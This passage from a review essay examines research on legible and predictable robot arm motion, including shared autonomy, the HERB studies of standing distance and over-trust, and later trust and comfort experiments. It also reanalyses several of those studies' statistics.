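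These figures may overstate how much people understood. A robot that steers aside early puts the pair on course for a comfortable pass even if the pedestrian never notices, and the robots that signalled a side did more of the avoiding. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was headed, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The timing analysis was exploratory, and they added it afterwards.

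In shared control, the joystick arrangement that Jonnavittula and Losey used, the person already knows the goal, because it is their own. What the user cannot see is whether the robot has guessed it correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot show its guess through the way it moved. At each moment it scores a possible movement a by how much better that movement fits the goal it has inferred than the most plausible alternative:

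legibility of a = log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | best alternative)

Here P is the probability that a person pursuing that goal would make the movement. The robot then picks the movement that best combines this score with closeness to the inferred goal. A weight sets how much legibility counts, and a weight of zero gives ordinary shared control. Because the robot scores one step at a time, it can respond to whatever the user does next, whereas the 2013 planner works out a whole path in advance.

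Liu and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with 20 people and two targets in almost the same direction. Halfway through each attempt, they paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, compared with 96% with moderate legibility and 99% with a higher setting. The higher setting did not improve ratings of collaboration, and some people found it too assertive.

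Fifteen people used a joystick to move a real robot arm to one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance lowered their effort on the joystick by 27% (p = .004), but it raised the average task time by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. The reported test statistic implies that all 15 people were slower with it. The tea study could not show this slowdown because its motions had equal durations. In the simulation, Liu and colleagues defined effort as the average input at each moment. If they did the same with the real arm, the total input over a whole reach fell by only about 18%, because the reaches took longer.

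The joystick users' gains are hard to compare with the 33% from the tea study. Participants in the tea study used the robot's motion to decide what to do next, so they benefited by starting sooner. Joystick users benefited by doing less, because they could let go and let the robot finish once its motion confirmed its guess. Someone with limited use of their hands may well accept an extra second in exchange for less work, but a person waiting for a cup may not.

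The increase from 54% to 96% also comes only from the simulation, since the researchers thought it unsafe to stop the real arm halfway to ask questions. They did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to spot, but a confident robot takes more control in their system, so the mistake might be harder for the user to correct.

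## Comfort, trust and what people think they expected

A person who knows how a robot arm will move might also feel safer beside it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in 2014 by measuring how close people would stand to HERB before and after familiarization.

### Standing beside the arm

They recruited 16 people from the local community and marked the floor every five inches, starting next to the robot. The experimenter explained that HERB was about to reach for a bottle. Each person then stood as close beside the robot as they could while still feeling confident that the arm would not hit them. Eight people then watched videos of the more natural motion, eight watched videos of the less natural motion, and everyone chose a spot again.

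Before the videos, people stood an average of about 33 inches from the arm. Afterwards, they stood 7.35 inches closer (p = .0031). Their ratings of whether they would feel comfortable working side by side with the robot barely changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7, but the first rating left little room for improvement.

HERB's arm could touch a person 45 inches away, so most people were within its full range from the start. After familiarization, eight of the 16 stood too close for the reach HERB was going to make. Dragan and Srinivasa call this over-trust, meaning people relied on the robot more than was safe. They suggest less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because people would keep their distance.

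The evidence for this is weak. The increase in over-trust was only marginally significant (χ² = 3.56, p = .059). Eight people stood too close after the videos, and probably three did before, since a likelihood-ratio test on those counts gives the same statistic. But such a test treats the 32 positions as coming from 32 different people. Even if all three stayed too close and five others joined them, an exact test on the people who changed gives p = .0625. The evidence for a difference between the motions is weaker still. Five of the eight people who saw the natural motion stood too close, compared with three of the eight who saw the less natural one, and chance would often produce a gap that large.

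No participants repeated the test without watching the videos, and people may step closer the second time simply because they have already stood next to the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa also point out that participants had to translate what they saw on a screen into distances in a room, and some may have done this badly.

Familiarization may have made people's estimates more accurate rather than making them over-trust the robot. After the videos, their average position closely matched the safe distance, and when people estimate a distance correctly on average, about half of them will guess too short. Before the videos, they left an average of roughly seven inches to spare. Given how much their positions varied, three or four of the 16 would then be expected to stand too close. On this reading, the more accurate estimates removed people's margin for error, and the instruction to stand as close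 as possible gave them no reason to keep one. Making the robot harder to predict might restore the margin, but a line on the floor would also do so.

### Do people trust an unreliable robot less?

In support of their suggestion, Dragan and Srinivasa write that "unreliable behavior increases trust". Their argument depends on the opposite claim, that people are warier of a robot they cannot rely on. They cite *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), in which participants took a robot through a slalom course and could let it drive itself, but in that mode it sometimes turned the wrong way. Drops in the robot's reliability affected participants' trust.

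"Increases" is almost certainly a slip for "decreases", judging by two related papers. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the slalom data and found that, among people who had changed the driving mode after a warning about a wrong turn, those who had received more warnings trusted the robot less (r = −.40). *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), which shares two authors with the slalom study, cites that study as finding that trust dropped when reliability was low.

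Even with the word corrected, the citation gives the suggestion little support. The slalom robot failed at its task, whereas HERB reached the bottle every time but took a path people did not expect. Lower trust did not reliably make people more cautious in the slalom, either. Kaniarasu and colleagues found that people with more warnings also left the robot to drive itself more of the time (r = .42). They suspect these people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier way of driving.

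Odd motion can also reassure people when it should not. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper report comments from Amazon warehouse workers about robots that move carts. One worker saw a robot stop abruptly for no apparent reason, concluded that it had good brakes and thought it could stop for a person. The worker did not know whether the robot could detect people.

### How people rated the three motions

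In the 2015 tea-order experiment, participants rated functional, predictable and legible motion on fluency, trust, safety and comfort, capability, how much the robot contributed and how close they felt to it. Functional motion scored significantly lower than the other two on every scale. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, most of all on fluency, but none of those differences was significant. The two scored the same on safety. Dragan and colleagues did not find this surprising, because knowing where an arm is going does not necessarily make a person feel safer next to it.

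People's main complaint about functional motion was that they could not coordinate with the robot. Some leaned back or carried their ingredients to the tray by a curved route, as if to avoid the arm, while others kept working undisturbed. Dragan and colleagues wonder whether being in a laboratory made participants trust the robot too much. One item on the trust scale was about whether the robot did "the right thing at the right time", so a low score could come from someone who felt perfectly safe but had to wait too long to find out which cup was next.

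When people had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred legible motion and one preferred functional motion, which leaves five for predictable motion. If people liked legible and predictable motion equally, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. Dragan and colleagues report a stronger result for legible over predictable motion (p < .01), but it comes from a score that combines preference with which program people found easiest and which they were fastest with. Part of that score repeats the finding that people coordinated better.

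The analysis of the ratings may have missed a modest difference. It has the same 51 degrees of freedom as the timing analysis, so it apparently also treated consistent differences between people, such as a habit of giving high ratings, as noise.

In the abstract of her thesis, Dragan writes more broadly that predictability and legibility increase "subjective metrics such as trust or comfort". This is accurate if the comparison is with functional motion, specifically paths that the researchers had picked because they were misleading. It does not show that people trust a legible robot more than a predictable one. Wang and colleagues, drawing on several earlier studies, list trust, comfort and perceived safety among the benefits of legible motion. A review, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), reports more narrowly that people in the tea experiment inferred the goal sooner but did not feel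 safer.

### Searching and trickery

Some participants saw a purpose in the random detours of functional motion. One thought the robot "appeared to be searching" before it chose a cup. Others said it had tricked them, was playing on purpose or had its own agenda. A couple of people rated the functional program the most intelligent of the three, possibly for this reason.

They gave much less credit to the planner that did take them into account. When they rated whether the robot could reason about how to make its target easier to predict, legible motion averaged only slightly higher than predictable motion (5.27 compared with 5.11). People did find the target easier to predict with legible motion (6.61 compared with 6), and a few noticed that the wide movements helped. One compared the start of the reach to pointing. But three participants called functional motion "exaggerated", although it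 wasn't planned to be.

### Which motion did people expect?

The tea-order participants tended to rate legible motion as more predictable than predictable motion. Dragan and colleagues had worded the questions to prevent a misunderstanding, asking, for example, whether the reach matched what the person would have expected "given the cup it was reaching for".

They explain this as rationalization, in which people decide afterwards that they had expected the motion that was easiest to work with. They point out that ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at .91. That correlation is weak evidence by itself because it includes functional motion, which people found both hard to read and unexpected. If one motion scores low on both scales and two score high on both, the scales will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

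The reported F values show how much this matters. If both analyses had 2 and 51 degrees of freedom, the type of motion accounts for about 73% of the variation in the legibility ratings and 66% of the variation in the predictability ratings. Differences between the motions could then produce a correlation of up to

√(.73 × .66) ≈ .69

without any further link. To reach .91, the two ratings must also have correlated at about .7 among people rating the same motion. That could be rationalization, but it could also mean that some people give high marks for everything. A better test would be whether the people who found legible motion clearer than predictable motion were the same people who found it more expected, and Dragan and colleagues do not report one.

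They ran an online follow-up with 16 people who had no tea to prepare and so no need to guess the robot's goal. Participants saw a reach from the practice round, thought about how they expected the robot to move in the test situation, and then watched the predictable and legible motions. They chose the predictable motion as the better match to their expectations about 70% of the time (p = .0251).

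With only 16 choices, a preference of about 70% cannot produce that p-value. A one-sided test on 22 choices out of 32 gives .0251, so each person probably chose twice. A two-sided test would give about .05. The test also assumes that a person's two choices are independent, which is doubtful. If everyone had chosen the same motion both times, the result would be 11 people out of 16, and the one-sided p would be about .11.

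The follow-up also differed from the tea task in more than the need to guess. It used different participants, who watched videos and chose between two motions instead of rating each one. The original ratings may also have another explanation. By the ambiguous third order, participants had already watched two reaches of the same type in that round, and may have learned to expect the sideways swing. If so, their ratings were correct and reflected familiarization. Dragan and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether legible motion becomes predictable with experience.

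The participants' comments are harder to explain by learning. Some called legible motion "direct" or "efficient", although it was the longer path. Some called predictable motion inefficient, and one participant described it as "going towards the other cup initially", which it did not do. Learning to expect one path should not make people misremember the shape of another. Only a few people made these comments, but they are a good reason to ask people what they expect before the robot moves. Dragan and Srinivasa did this in 2014, when they had people describe the reach before watching it.

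### Room to work

If legible motion makes people more comfortable, it should help first-time users, who know least about what a robot will do. For *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts on a table while a robot arm opposite them removed blocks from the same table. They did this 12 times and rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after each round.

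The researchers varied the arm's speed, whether its path was predictable or legible, and how far its workspace overlapped with the student's. Students were significantly more comfortable when the arm stayed out of the area where their hands were working (p = .0001). Neither legibility (p = .57) nor speed (p = .99) had a significant effect on comfort.

This does not rule out a benefit from legible motion. With 20 people on each side of the comparison, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. Howell and colleagues designed the legible paths by hand, so that the arm first lined up with the column containing the target block and then moved along it. They believed this would make the target clear but do not report testing whether students guessed it sooner. Students could also work on their bolts without knowing the target. In the early rounds they paused more when the legible motion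 was slow than when it was fast, and the researchers suspect the slow version confused them.

The result for overlap fits an earlier experiment. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, published in 2015, Lasota and Shah compared a robot that took the shortest path with one that adapted its path to the person. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster, spent 19.9% more time moving at the same time as the robot and had 15.1% more space between themselves and it. They also said they felt safer and more comfortable. Greater distance went with greater comfort in this experiment, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa had taken a smaller distance as a sign of comfort. Both can be right, but distance alone is a poor measure of how people feel, because in one case the robot made room and in the other the person decided how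 much room was needed.

In focus groups, the Amazon workers also asked for robots to stay 10 to 15 feet away, especially when moving fast, and to pass people predictably, such as by continuing in a straight line. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people rated a robot that slowed down while avoiding a person as more hesitant, weaker and rougher than one that sped up. The differences were small, about 0.3 points on the scale from confident to hesitant.

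### Understanding without more trust

Recent studies comparing trust across types of motion have not found that clearer motion reliably increases it. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people online short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. Without any signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what they would get by guessing among the six answers. When the robot leaned, gestured with its arm or crouched to show what it was about to do, accuracy rose to about 44%. Trust did not differ significantly between any conditions.

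Confidence fell slightly, from about 4.7 out of 7 with no signal to about 4.2 with expressive motion, even though people were right three times as often with the motion. Written and spoken messages led to better accuracy, at 88% and 82%, and higher confidence. Cohen and colleagues did not optimise the robot's movements for legibility, so a planner might do better than their gestures. Online viewers also faced no physical risk, so their trust ratings are a limited guide to how people would behave beside the robot.

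In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) had 14 people hold a beaker while a real robot arm poured in coarse salt, which the participants believed was a hazardous chemical. After each round, participants said whether they trusted the new motion more than their favourite so far. The researchers trained a model to predict these choices and found that smoother or more gently curved paths did not consistently go with greater trust. They suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements.

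They call the measure of curvature "legibility", but it is not legibility in Dragan and Srinivasa's sense. It doesn't account for the robot's possible goals, and it scores the straightest path highest, so a planner that swings the hand wide to rule out the other cup would score lower.
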